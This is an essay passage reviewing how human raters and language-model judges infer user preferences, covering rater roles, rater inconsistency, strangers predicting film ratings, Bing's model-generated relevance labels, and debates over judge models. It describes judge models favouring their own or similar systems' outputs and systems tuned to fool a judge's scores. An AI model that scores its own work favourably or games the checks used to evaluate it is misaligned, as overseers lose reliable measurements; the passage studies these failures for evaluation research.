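### Extending judgement, giving evidence and exercising authority

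Whether disagreement between raters is a problem depends on their role, and Coyne describes three. Raters *extend* the designers' judgement if they answer as the designers would have, and the designers can then overrule them at will. Raters give *evidence* if they know something the designers don't, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe or what a community finds offensive. The designers would then be irrational to ignore them. Raters have *authority* if their judgement counts because of who they are. For instance, a random or representative group could act as a small legislature if the developer had agreed to accept its decisions.

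Raters who predict what a user wants are giving evidence about that user's preference. Coyne mentions that raters can provide such evidence about a community by being good at detecting its views or by being a representative sample of its members. Sampling does not work for an individual, so raters can provide evidence about what the woman planning three days in Rome wants only if they are good at reading her request.

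Coyne argues that each role calls for a different way of choosing, instructing, checking and combining raters. The last row of the table applies the same reasoning to predictions about a single user, which Coyne does not treat separately.

| Raters' task | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer fits our policy? | Designers' labels, or agreement between raters | A single verdict, with disagreement as noise |
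| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Is this true, given what you know? | Agreement between raters | Usually a single verdict |
| Give evidence about a community's preferences | A representative sample, or good judges of the community | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | Percentages, so that minorities stay visible |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | Whatever rule is fair, perhaps a majority vote |
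| Predict one user's preference | People with a record of predicting such users well | Which answer would this user choose? | The user's own choice | An average for each user, with different users kept apart |

Coyne classes InstructGPT as a case of extension, on the evidence of the screening test and a remark by Ouyang and colleagues that "we are aligning to our preferences". But that remark comes from a list of caveats, and the same researchers told raters to infer what the customer intended. InstructGPT may better fit an exception that Coyne allows, in which the designers themselves want raters to track somebody else's judgement. Such designers should choose raters for their skill at tracking that judgement, whether or not the raters resemble the designers. OpenAI's screening test measured agreement with researchers who, like the raters, had not written the customers' prompts.

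Coyne also criticises the instruction to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", because a rater could not tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. This criticism seems fair for "harmless" but less so for "helpful", which the guidance tied to the user's intention, although its advice on borderline cases was for raters to use their own preferences.

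Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit in 2022, and did not select them for agreement. Coyne reads this as treating the workers as sources of evidence. This approach avoids copying the researchers' misreadings, but it also leaves workers free to report their own tastes.

Coyne mainly recommends splitting the task so that separate raters judge accuracy, offensiveness and style under instructions suited to each. This would also make predicted preferences easier to check. A rater who only picks the best response overall doesn't give his reasons, but if he separately records how much detail he thinks the user wants, the developer can compare that prediction with what the user says.

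### Whether ratings express preferences at all

A rater may also have no real judgement to report. Ghafouri and colleagues tested for this by checking whether each rater scored similar items consistently. They used two public datasets: PRISM, in which people scored answers from AI systems, and PluriHarms, in which people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Software picked out pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and the researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20 per cent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

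In one extreme case, a person gave the same exchange, in which a user typed "Hello" and the system offered to help, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another, a person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness, but rated an equivalent request in different words 0. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They judged that 25 reflected no preference and 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot.

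The 36 per cent figure for PluriHarms probably overstates the problem. Only three of the seven prompt pairs in that analysis were equivalent. In each of the other four, one prompt was more harmful, so a careful rater should have scored the two differently. Scores for the equivalent pairs differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of cases, which is still a lot.

The 18.6 per cent of majority verdicts that flipped when the most inconsistent raters were removed also come from PluriHarms. They flipped because the more consistent half of the raters gave higher harm scores on average, so removing inconsistent raters left a stricter panel. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not random noise that cancels out.

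They may be right, but the scale could produce some of this pattern. Someone who gives nearly every prompt 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may select strict raters whether or not their judgement is better. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily use those traits to screen out inconsistent raters when hiring.

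These datasets tell us only a limited amount about predicting users, because the people in them were giving their own ratings, not predicting someone else's. A rater with no settled view about the pace of a holiday might still notice that a user mentioned her mother and correctly predict that the user would want less walking. InstructGPT's raters also ranked answers against each other, and scores can drift without changing a ranking. The person who gave one answer 87 and later 54 might have preferred it to the alternative both times.

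A rater's inconsistency limits accuracy by the same arithmetic as disagreement between two raters. A rater who reverses his choice on 20 per cent of repeated comparisons can match a user with a fixed preference at most 90 per cent of the time. If the user has no real preference either, as with the wording of a greeting, a bad prediction does little harm.

### Developers' rules on inferring what users want

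OpenAI now publishes rules for how its models themselves should make such guesses, in a document called the Model Spec, and issued the latest version on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the new version is based on faithfulness to human intent, which requires models to understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, instead of just following instructions literally.

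Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the document. If someone wants help comparing job offers, the model may consider a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows the assumption and lets them correct it. InstructGPT's customers couldn't correct a rater's assumptions about them because they never saw those assumptions. Showing the assumption makes a mistake less harmful, at least for users who read carefully enough to notice it.

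OpenAI has also dropped most of its detailed rules on style. Infobae reports that the company now argues that style should adapt to each user, and that the user's comments and context are the evidence of their preferences. Coyne would give developers more say, because they own the product and nobody else has a right to be consulted about its tone. But Coyne grants that raters may know more than designers about what customers like. Coyne's argument can settle who is entitled to choose a style, but a developer that wants to satisfy users still has to find out what they prefer.

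The rules let users and developers explicitly ask for an answer from a particular perspective. The model should not infer that they want one merely because it predicts they would like it, even if that prediction is correct.

Other limits come from the order of authority. OpenAI sets the outer bounds, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. The highest-level instructions come only from the Spec itself. Users can override a "user-level" principle only by explicitly asking, while a "guideline" is a weaker default that can also give way to a wish inferred from context.

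The overriding considerations include the company's interests as well as safety. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, which predates the October revision, lists three goals: empowering developers and users, preventing serious harm, and maintaining the company's "license to operate". After its 2025 survey of about 1,000 people, OpenAI also changed the Spec in places where participants had disagreed with it. In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence but had no authority, because the company made the decision.

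According to thezvi, under the Spec the model should also check with a person if it expects they would not endorse their request on reflection. This is a sensible use of an uncertain prediction because it leaves the decision with the user. But thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases, where an overseer with the wrong tradeoff is most likely to make mistakes.

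Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is the constitution it wrote for its assistant, Claude. Thezvi says the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while the Spec emphasises principles and rules of action, and thinks the Spec's latest revision widened this difference. In constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method, a judge model compares answers by applying written principles. Coyne analyses this as a mix of roles, in which the designers extend their own judgement by choosing the principles and the judge model supplies evidence, drawn from its training text, about how they apply. If one principle was to favour the answer the user would want, the judge model would have the same task as InstructGPT's raters, who had to interpret a prompt without being able to ask the stranger who wrote it what they meant.

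## Strangers predicting other people's film ratings

InstructGPT's raters guessed what customers wanted, but OpenAI never checked those guesses with the customers. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Standing in Your Shoes*, ran this kind of check on film ratings. They recruited 16 users, who each picked 15 films they had seen, rated them from 1 to 5 and wrote a sentence explaining each rating. Six recommender systems, programs that suggest items to a user, then recommended three films each, which the users also rated.

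A separate group of 19 assessors acted as overseers. An assessor read a user's 15 ratings and reviews, wrote a description of the user's tastes, and predicted how the user would rate each suggested film. About three assessors made predictions for each of the 284 user-film pairs, for a total of 870 predictions.

The users' ratings of the suggested films are first-party labels, but some may be the users' own predictions, because users could apparently read a synopsis and rate a film they had not seen.

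### Accuracy against simple baselines

Assessors predicted the user's exact rating 32.9 per cent of the time and came within one point 77.8 per cent of the time. If ratings of 4 and 5 count as "like" and the rest as "dislike", assessors were right 62.1 per cent of the time. The correlation between their predictions and the users' ratings was about 0.36.

Lu and colleagues call this accuracy high in their abstract, but the users' ratings allow a stricter test. From 1 to 5, the users' ratings had shares of 4.9, 22.2, 22.6, 31.4 and 18.9 per cent. Anyone who knew those shares could do fairly well by giving the same answer every time:

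| Measure | One assessor | Best constant answer | Three assessors combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rating | 32.9% | 31.4% (always 4) | 36.3% |
| Within one point | 77.8% | 76.2% (always 3) | 82.0% |
| Like or dislike | 62.1% | 50.3% (always "like") | 64.4% |
| Root-mean-square error, in points | 1.24 | 1.16 (always 3.37) | |

On exact and near matches, a single assessor barely beat a constant answer. Assessors were better at telling likes from dislikes, where Cohen's kappa works out at about 0.24. With only 284 pairings, the 62.1 per cent would have a margin of error of nearly 6 points even if the pairings were independent, and those that share a user are not. The 12-point lead over "always like" is probably real, but the leads of less than 2 points on exact and near matches could easily be luck. Lu and colleagues did not have users rate the films twice, so it is unclear how much of the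 disagreement came from the users' own inconsistency.

The assessors' root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses most, was higher than that of always guessing 3.37, the users' average. Their predictions still contained information. Moving every prediction about 60 per cent of the way towards the average would have cut the error to about 1.09. A developer with some first-party labels could make that correction, but it would not change which of two films had the higher prediction, so it would not help a reward model trained on comparisons.

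Lu and colleagues also turned the ratings into comparisons between two films. Excluding ties, assessors matched the user's order 53.9 per cent of the time. This probably understates how well they could choose if they had to pick one film, because the calculation seems to count a miss whenever an assessor gave both films the same rating. Otherwise, the equivalent figure for likes and dislikes, 44.3 per cent, would mean that assessors did worse than guessing.

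### Where the assessors went wrong

On average, the assessors slightly overestimated how much users would like the films (3.44 points predicted against 3.37 actual). They predicted a 1 or a 5 for 16.4 per cent of films, while users gave those ratings to 23.8 per cent. They had the most trouble with films that users disliked, predicting a 1 or 2 for only 19.2 per cent of films when users gave those ratings to 27.1 per cent.

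Cautious guessing alone would produce some of this pattern. An assessor who has little idea what a user will think, and so guesses near 3.44, will be off by 2.4 points on a film the user rates 1 but only 1.6 on a film the user rates 5.

Dislikes were also harder to predict in a second test, in which users marked each film's attributes, such as its genre and actors, as positive, neutral or negative. Assessors identified 46 per cent of the attributes that users liked and 32 per cent of those they disliked. When assessors predicted a dislike, they were right only a quarter of the time. Users disliked only about 5 per cent of attributes, which makes dislikes hard for anyone to pick out. The histories may also have contained few clues about dislikes, because users had chosen to watch the films in them.

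Combining three assessors' predictions helped only a little because they tended to make the same mistakes. Any two assessors agreed on like or dislike 67.8 per cent of the time, but assessors were right only 62.1 per cent of the time, which implies that both were wrong about 22 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 14 per cent, and a majority vote of three would have been right about 68 per cent of the time instead of 64.4. All three had read the same 15 reviews, so an unrepresentative set would have misled them all. Even when two assessors agreed, they were right only about 68 per cent of the time.

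### Ranking systems and serving one person

The same predictions worked much better for ranking the six recommender systems. Lu and colleagues scored each system by whether it placed films that users liked near the top of its list, once using the users' ratings and once using the assessors' predictions. Both sets of scores put the systems in the same order.

To see how stable this was, they repeatedly resampled the data and calculated *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.77 when systems had to rank all the films and 0.63 when they ranked a sample. Six systems form 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.77 means about 13 pairs were in the same order. In a third test, which scored systems on how well they predicted ratings, tau was 0.87, but that test included only three systems.

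Researchers usually compare recommenders by hiding some of a user's past ratings and checking whether each system suggests the hidden films. When Lu and colleagues did this, the resulting rankings of the systems had taus of only 0.28, 0.20 and 0.50 with the users' ratings of the suggested films. This method is a weak baseline for the assessors because it relied on five hidden ratings per user. The two ranking tests also treated every film the user had not rated as one they disliked, so a system got no credit for finding an unfamiliar film that the user would love. The assessors, by contrast, had judged the films that the systems suggested. One of the six systems picked films at random, which made part of the ranking easy to get right.

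Prediction errors can cancel out when comparing systems. If assessors are wrong equally often about every system, their mistakes narrow the measured gap between two systems, as random label errors do between two answers, but the better system still comes out ahead with enough predictions. But if a user dislikes a film, an assessor with 62 per cent accuracy has a 38 per cent chance of recommending it to her, and correct predictions about other people don't help her.

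A developer deciding which of two versions of an assistant to release only needs to know which is better across many users, and predictions that are 62 per cent accurate may be enough for that. That accuracy is poor if the developer wants a reward signal that fits each answer to the person asking, because each prediction then matters separately.

The errors also cancel out only if they are unrelated to the systems being compared. If assessors overrate famous films, they will favour whichever system suggests more of them, and adding more users or assessors will not remove this bias.

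### Earlier comparisons with algorithms and other tastes

*Who predicts better?* (Krishnan, Narayanashetty and colleagues, 2008) compared human predictions with those of the recommender on MovieLens, a film-rating website. People saw a user's past ratings and predicted the user's ratings of other films. According to the summary in *A Crowd of Your Own* (Organisciak, Teevan and colleagues, 2014), the recommender was more accurate on average, but people did better for users with unusual or eclectic tastes. MovieLens used collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's ratings from those of people with similar tastes, and few people share an eclectic user's tastes. The recommender's overall advantage therefore came partly from first-party labels, since it could use other users' own ratings of the same films.

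Organisciak and colleagues tested strangers' predictions in areas where no such data existed. Their workers saw ten of a person's ratings and guessed the other 90, for pictures of salt shakers and of restaurant dishes. Workers could double their pay of one dollar by guessing accurately. The researchers compared these guesses with the workers' own tastes, including the tastes of whichever worker had most resembled the person on an earlier set of 20 pictures. The figures are root-mean-square errors on a five-point scale, so lower is better:

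| Source of the prediction | Salt shakers | Boston dishes | Seattle dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stranger's own ratings | 1.64 | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| Average of three strangers' own ratings | 1.51 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| One stranger's guess | 1.29 | 1.53 | 1.57 |
| Average of five strangers' guesses | 1.07 | 1.38 | 1.28 |
| Own ratings of the best match among ten strangers | 1.35 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Trying to predict the other person's taste worked well for salt shakers but added almost nothing for food. Five people guessing what somebody would find appetising did about as well as three people reporting what they themselves found appetising. Organisciak and colleagues think this is because taste in salt shakers depends mostly on visible style, while taste in food depends on things that a few ratings don't reveal. The guesses covered only four people per task, so the exact figures are uncertain.

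Projection is usually a source of error, but it worked best for food because the researchers had first found a worker with similar tastes. Similar tastes seem to help only when people report their own preferences. In the 2008 film study, workers whose tastes better matched the user's were no better at explicitly predicting the user's ratings.

A third task was closer to judging an assistant's answers. Workers saw which passages one person had highlighted in a film review, then highlighted other reviews as they thought that person would. On average they did slightly worse than workers who highlighted what interested them. A few were very good, but the workers who did best on one set of reviews were often not the best on another. In the rating tasks, choosing workers by their past accuracy did improve the predictions. Choosing raters by how well they have predicted users may therefore work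 for some tasks and not for others.

These differences make it risky to apply the 62 per cent figure to AI assistants. A rater who compares two chatbot answers often sees only a single request from the user, which is much less information than 15 ratings with reasons. But raters can reject plainly bad answers, like many of GPT-3's, without knowing the user.

### Language models as assessors

A judge model can read far more of a user's history than a paid assessor would. In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Spotify had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, summarise 90 days of a person's listening and then judge whether new podcast episodes would suit them. They compared its judgments with those of 47 listeners. On single episodes it scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When it chose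 between two sets of recommendations, it agreed with the listener in 31 of 47 cases (66 per cent).

That is close to the accuracy of the film assessors, and the errors were in the same direction. In 17 per cent of cases, the model approved an episode that the listener did not consider a good fit. Listeners said they also cared about the host, the tone and whether they already knew the show. Some wanted variety and others wanted more of the same. Several found that their profile left out favourite hosts or reflected only what they had played recently.

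Otero and Parapar (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, found the same contrast between predicting individuals' ratings and ranking systems. They used an open model, Llama 4 Scout, to predict film ratings that 500 MovieLens users had already given. When the model read a user's past ratings, its average error was 0.62 points. When it also read its own summary of the user's tastes, the error rose to 0.91, but its ranking of 31 recommender runs matched the users' ranking slightly better. Across all the versions they tried, the rank correlation (tau) between the model's ranking and the users' was between 0.92 and 1.00.

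Those taus probably overstate how well the model did. It rated only films that the users had rated, and the usual scoring method counts every other film as a failure. A recommender could therefore do well under either set of labels just by suggesting films that the users had watched. When the model also judged films with no user rating, tau fell to between 0.77 and 0.82. Otero and Parapar point out that some change is desirable, because the original ranking favours systems that suggest popular films. But without users' ratings of the added films, they could not show that the new ranking was more accurate.

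Que, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation*, avoided this gap by using data with few or no missing answers. In one dataset, about 1,400 people each left feedback on the same 3,300 or so videos. The researchers told their judge model to reject an item unless the evidence for it was very strong, to counter the tendency to approve too much. For videos, the judge model's rankings of recommenders had taus of 0.43 to 0.71 with rankings based on the full feedback, compared with 0.14 to 0.29 for held-out history. For clothes, its taus ranged from 0.21 to 0.79 depending on the measure. It beat held-out history in every comparison, but its rankings were not consistently reliable. The video data also counted a video as liked if someone had watched it at least twice, so it recorded behaviour rather than stated preferences.

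A judge model's errors can fail to cancel out, for example when it favours popular titles. When Otero and Parapar used a judge model to fill in missing film ratings, most versions weakened the link between a recommender's score and the popularity of its suggestions. The version that was given only past ratings strengthened the link on one of two measures, perhaps because the famous titles in a user's history led it to approve other famous titles. In a collection of only popular books, filling in missing ratings mostly strengthened the link. Otero and Parapar warn that a judge model may favour recommendations made by other language models.

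## Search labels at Bing checked against real searchers

The film study tested overseers against 16 users. Microsoft has run the same kind of test for its Bing search engine, using millions of comparisons from people who had typed the queries themselves. Microsoft now uses a judge model for much of the work that paid raters used to do.

A *relevance label* records how useful a page is for a particular search. Search companies use these labels to compare versions of an engine without testing each one on the public, and to train the ranker, which orders the results. The searcher is the best judge of what was useful, but few searchers label results, so companies pay other people to do it.

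Raters misread some searches in predictable ways. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, give the example of a searcher who only wants to reach a particular site. Someone might type a library's name because she wants to renew a book on its website. A rater who thinks she wants information about the library could prefer an encyclopedia article about it, and a ranker that learned from his label would put the article first. Hiring more raters only produces more wrong labels if raters generally make the same mistake.

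The usual remedy is to study real searchers, find out where raters go wrong and train the raters to do better. Google's guidelines for its search raters are more than 170 pages long.

### Choosing a judge model that agrees with searchers

Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft used searchers' labels differently, and began by collecting careful labels from the searchers themselves. Employees and contractors marked results as good, neutral or bad during their ordinary searches, and members of the public sent in feedback. People did this at or near the time of the search, with the whole results page in view. Each record included the query, a description of what the searcher wanted, details such as location and date, and at least two results. Microsoft staff reviewed some of the labels before adding them to the collection.

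The researchers then turned the marks into pairs of results in which the searcher had preferred one to the other. At the time of the study they had about 2.5 million pairs, in about ten languages and from about fifty countries. They tried several prompts for a language model and kept the one whose scores most often put the preferred result first. Bing used that model and prompt to label results in bulk, and by late 2022 it was using language models, alongside expert human labellers, for most of its offline measurements.

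Every week, trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent work, and a specialist team investigates any change in how often or where the assessors and the model disagree. Large changes are rare, and the team sides with the model as often as with the assessors. The model also repeatedly labels a fixed set of queries, so that engineers notice if its behaviour drifts. These checks catch sudden faults well, but the assessors are third parties too, so only the searchers' own labels can reveal a misreading that the assessors and the model share.

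Thomas and colleagues compared four kinds of overseer, with typical crowd workers as the baseline:

| Overseer | Accuracy | Throughput | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 1/15 | 5 |
| Employees | +24% | 1/100 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 10 | 1/20 |

These are Microsoft's own figures, and they depend on its contracts and training. They are also relative, so they don't show whether GPT-4 was nearly perfect or only about as good as the film assessors. If accuracy means the share of pairs in the right order, and the percentages are ratios, GPT-4's accuracy could be anywhere from 64 per cent, if typical crowd workers did no better than guessing, to 100 per cent, if they were right about 78 per cent of the time.

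GPT-4's lead over employees is also small, at about 3 per cent. It is still impressive, because some of the searchers' labels came from employees, so the employees were partly predicting their colleagues' preferences. GPT-4 costs 1/160 as much as employees and works a thousand times as fast.

The savings from cheaper labels and more accurate labels multiply. Suppose that typical crowd workers order 70 per cent of pairs correctly and GPT-4 orders 90 per cent correctly. If their errors are random, the crowd's labels shrink the measured margin between two search systems to 0.4 of its true size, and GPT-4's shrink it to 0.8. GPT-4 then needs a quarter as many labels to detect the same difference, each at a twentieth of the price, so the comparison costs about an eightieth as much. This saving does not apply to errors shared across labels. Thomas and colleagues report that labelling more results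 let them detect smaller improvements.

The test was easier for the model than ordinary use would be, because its searches came with descriptions of what the searcher wanted. Thomas and colleagues expect less accurate labels on a sample of everyday queries, which have no descriptions. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) found in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* that judge models rate too many pages as relevant when they see only the query. They reduce this error by having a language model first write out what the searcher wants. But that description is also a guess, and a wrong guess about the library's name would carry over to every label for that search.

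### How much the wording matters

Thomas and colleagues ran their published experiments on prompts using data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The assessors made up the search topics themselves and then labelled the documents. Their labels are first-party in the sense that nobody knew better what the topics meant, although none of the assessors needed the information.

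GPT-4 labelled 3,000 documents under 32 versions of a prompt, and its agreement with the assessors, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Asking for separate scores for topicality and trustworthiness before the overall score raised kappa by 0.21 on average. Telling the model it was a search quality rater lowered kappa by 0.04, and asking it to simulate five raters lowered it by 0.13. The researchers had expected both instructions to help.

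They then paraphrased the best prompt in 42 ways, trying to keep the task the same, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. Two thirds of the documents were relevant, so if GPT-4 approved the same share, this means agreement on about 78 to 88 per cent of documents. Thomas and colleagues calculate a kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained human assessors in an earlier study. Depending on the prompt's wording, GPT-4 therefore ranged from about as good as a second human to clearly better, and the researchers could not tell from reading the prompts which would do well.

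A developer who writes one sensible prompt and never checks it against users cannot know where in such a range the prompt falls.

Thousands of labels, rather than millions, are enough for this check. Thomas and colleagues split the 3,000 documents into random halves 1,000 times, picked the best paraphrase on one half and tested it on the other. The chosen paraphrase beat the original prompt 989 times. Both halves covered the same 250 topics, so the result is weaker evidence that the choice would also do better on new topics. About 1,600 independent comparisons are enough to estimate an agreement rate near 80 per cent to within 2 points. A developer could collect that many first-party labels, use them to choose and calibrate a judge model, and then let the model produce the rest.

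Good average agreement can still hide systematic errors. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025), which Thomas co-wrote, found good overall agreement between some models and qualified human judges, but warned that agreement scores don't reveal weaknesses such as approving irrelevant passages stuffed with words from the query. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that several open models overrated passages in general, and that a passage's length affected its label even when its content stayed the same. The experiments with flipped labels showed that length-dependent errors are much worse for training than random ones.

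The direction of the bias can also change. On the TREC documents, GPT-4 with the best of the 32 prompts was too strict, labelling 44 per cent irrelevant compared with the assessors' 33 per cent. A correction based on one study could therefore make another judge model less accurate. To handle uneven performance, Bing splits its sample by attributes such as language, recency and topic, so it can see where the model does badly as well as how it does on average.

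### The argument for replacing human raters

The Bing study supports an argument with five premises:

1. A label is good if it matches what the searcher would have said.
2. Searchers cannot label enough results, so someone or something else must label most of them.
3. Where searchers have given labels, the judge model matches them more often than any available group of human raters does.
4. Those searches resemble the ones that the model will go on to label.
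5. The model's remaining errors do no more harm than the raters' errors would.

If all five hold, the company should replace the raters with the model, and the model's lower cost is another reason to do so.

The Bing results directly support the claim that the model matches searchers better, at least for web search. Thomas and colleagues point out that web search is in some ways an easy case. The model had learned from web text, and judging a public page requires no private information about the searcher. A request for a three-day plan for Rome depends much more on facts the user may not have mentioned, and judge models match users poorly on some tasks of that kind.

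It is less certain that the test searches resemble everyday ones, because of the missing descriptions and because people who give careful feedback may differ from those who don't. The best evidence on how much harm the remaining errors do is that Microsoft retrained parts of Bing's ranker on the model's labels and reports about six months' worth of improvement in a single step. Thomas and colleagues do not explain how they measured that improvement. It would be strong evidence if searchers judged the new results, but weak if the model that wrote the labels did.

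At most, the argument supports replacing one third party with another. It gives no reason to stop collecting labels from searchers, because Microsoft needed those labels to learn that GPT-4 was the better overseer.

Other companies have adopted the practice. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes using a language model's labels to measure whether changes to Pinterest's search improved relevance in live experiments.

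### The circularity objection

A judge model's labels are a poor test of a search system that engineers have tuned to them. Suppose the judge model classifies 80 per cent of pages as the searcher would. A system that copies the judge model scores 100 per cent by its labels. A better system, which matches the searcher 90 per cent of the time and makes unrelated errors, scores only 74 per cent, so engineers who trusted the scores would choose the copy over the better system.

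Ian Soboroff, a NIST researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) that finding relevant documents and judging their relevance are the same problem, since both require predicting what is relevant. The source of the judgments also limits how good a system can appear, because departing from those judgments can only lower its score. If developers had a model that judged relevance well, he adds, they would use it as the search system.

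Soboroff accepts that human labels impose a ceiling too. He thinks this is tolerable because search systems have historically aimed for human performance, whereas using a model's labels treats an older model as the ideal and penalizes any newer model that improves on it.

The dispute sharpened over UMBRELA, a judge model that openly reproduces Bing's labeller. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) used it to evaluate 75 entries to a TREC competition. UMBRELA was often more lenient than NIST's assessors, partly because it drew inferences that a person would consider unwarranted. But it ranked the entries in nearly the same order, with a tau of 0.89, and the researchers concluded that its labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring system performance. An earlier paper, *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023),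 had found a similar correlation but advised against replacing people.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, replied that weak entries are easy to spot and raise the correlation. Among the 20 best entries by human labels, tau was only 0.51. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because entries of similar quality are hard to rank and the assessors had labelled only 27 queries. Still, researchers who claim to have improved on the best existing system need a judge that can distinguish between the top systems.

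Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every team adopted the judge model. They re-ordered each entry's results by UMBRELA's labels, then scored the new rankings with both those labels and the assessors'. Re-ordering raised the entries' scores under the assessors' labels. Twelve entries scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 under the assessors'. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 entries and to −0.40 among the top five, where the two sets of labels gave opposite orders for seven of the ten pairs. Re-ordering had also made the entries more alike, so they would have been harder to rank even for a fair judge.

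The labels improved the systems but were then no longer a reliable measure of them, as happens in overoptimisation. A developer could reasonably train on a judge model's labels, as Bing does, and still be wrong to trust the judge's scores for the trained system.

### Bias towards similar systems

A judge model may favour some systems even if nobody has tuned them to its judgements. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) used Google's Gemini models to judge rankings produced by language models and rankings built from human labels. The researchers had added deliberate mistakes to all but one of the rankings built from human labels. On queries from 2019, the error-free ranking scored 0.89 by human labels, and the best language-model ranker scored 0.75. Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed the order, scoring them 0.86 and 0.95. Gemini did not favour text that a language model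 had rewritten, so the bias seems to depend on which passages a ranker picks rather than how they are written.

The human labels that Balog and colleagues treat as the truth were bound to favour a ranking built from them. NIST's assessors labelled passages for questions that other people had typed into Bing. The experiment is good evidence that judge models and language-model rankers share preferences that the assessors lack. Only the original searchers could say whose preferences were closer to their own, and in Microsoft's own comparison the model's judgments were closer to the searchers' than those of human third parties were.

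Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, tested Soboroff's claim that ranking and judging are one task. They took eight models designed to re-order search results and used them as judges. These matched or beat UMBRELA in about 40 to 50 per cent of comparisons, which supports the claim. Each model also tended to rate its own rankings highest, followed by those of models from the same family. For example, two sizes of the model RankLLaMA each rated their own rankings first and the other's second.

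One suggested protection is to use a judge from a different model family than the system it scores, as *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) does when evaluating written reports. This should remove the most direct self-preference but may not be enough. In tests by Meng and colleagues, the RankLLaMA and monoT5 families gave higher scores to each other and lower scores to a third family that writes out its reasoning.

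Using several judges also has limits. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, found that adding test questions does not average out a judge model's biases. They rotate a panel of judges across the questions, which takes no more judgments than using one judge and cancels out differences in how high each judge tends to score. But if the whole panel overrates long answers, rotation does not correct that error.

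### Replies to the objection

Thomas and colleagues anticipated the worry about training. They suggest that labelling with an expensive model can be seen as a way to pass its ability on to a cheaper one, in which case copying the expensive model's quirks may matter less. This answers Soboroff's question about why anyone with a good judge wouldn't use it as the search engine: a model can be affordable for labelling a sample but too slow or costly to run on every page for every search. Soboroff allows that a model's labels may be useful as noisy training data. He also accepts them for evaluation if the judge has information that the systems being evaluated lack, for example from training on human labels for the same topics.

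Bing's judge model has some information of that kind, since its prompt was chosen based on searchers' labels and the test searches came with descriptions of what the searcher needed. Thomas and colleagues report no sign yet in their data that Bing is over-fitting to the model's quirks, because the model still agrees with searchers more than third-party raters do. They expect this could change as language models do more of the ranking, or as website owners start writing pages to get better labels from the model.

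The two sides disagree less about routine comparisons than their titles suggest. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of searches in Brazilian Portuguese, found that a judge model marked too many documents as relevant. The model could still rank systems on measures that gave weight to the order of results, but it was inadequate for measures that only counted the relevant documents in the first ten. The study recommends such labels as a possible baseline when a team can afford only one human annotator. Balog and colleagues would use judge models to choose which systems to put through a more expensive test with people, and they regard live use by real users as the most faithful test.

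First-party labels can avoid this circularity if developers keep them separate from the training labels and keep collecting new ones. Searchers can label only the results they were shown, so old labels don't cover a useful page that a new ranker finds for the first time. If developers repeatedly use the same labels to choose a prompt, the prompt will also start to fit the quirks of those labels. Microsoft has had to build harder sets over time because improved models scored too close to perfect on the old ones. An assistant's developer would likewise need new labels from users after each round of training.

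## Language models predicting an individual's choices

Bing's judge model had to match what searchers in general wanted from a query. The right answer to a request like the one for three days in Rome depends more on who is asking. Researchers have therefore given language models information about one person, such as a profile or a set of papers the person has picked, and tested whether the models can predict that person's preferences.

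### Predicting a choice from a profile

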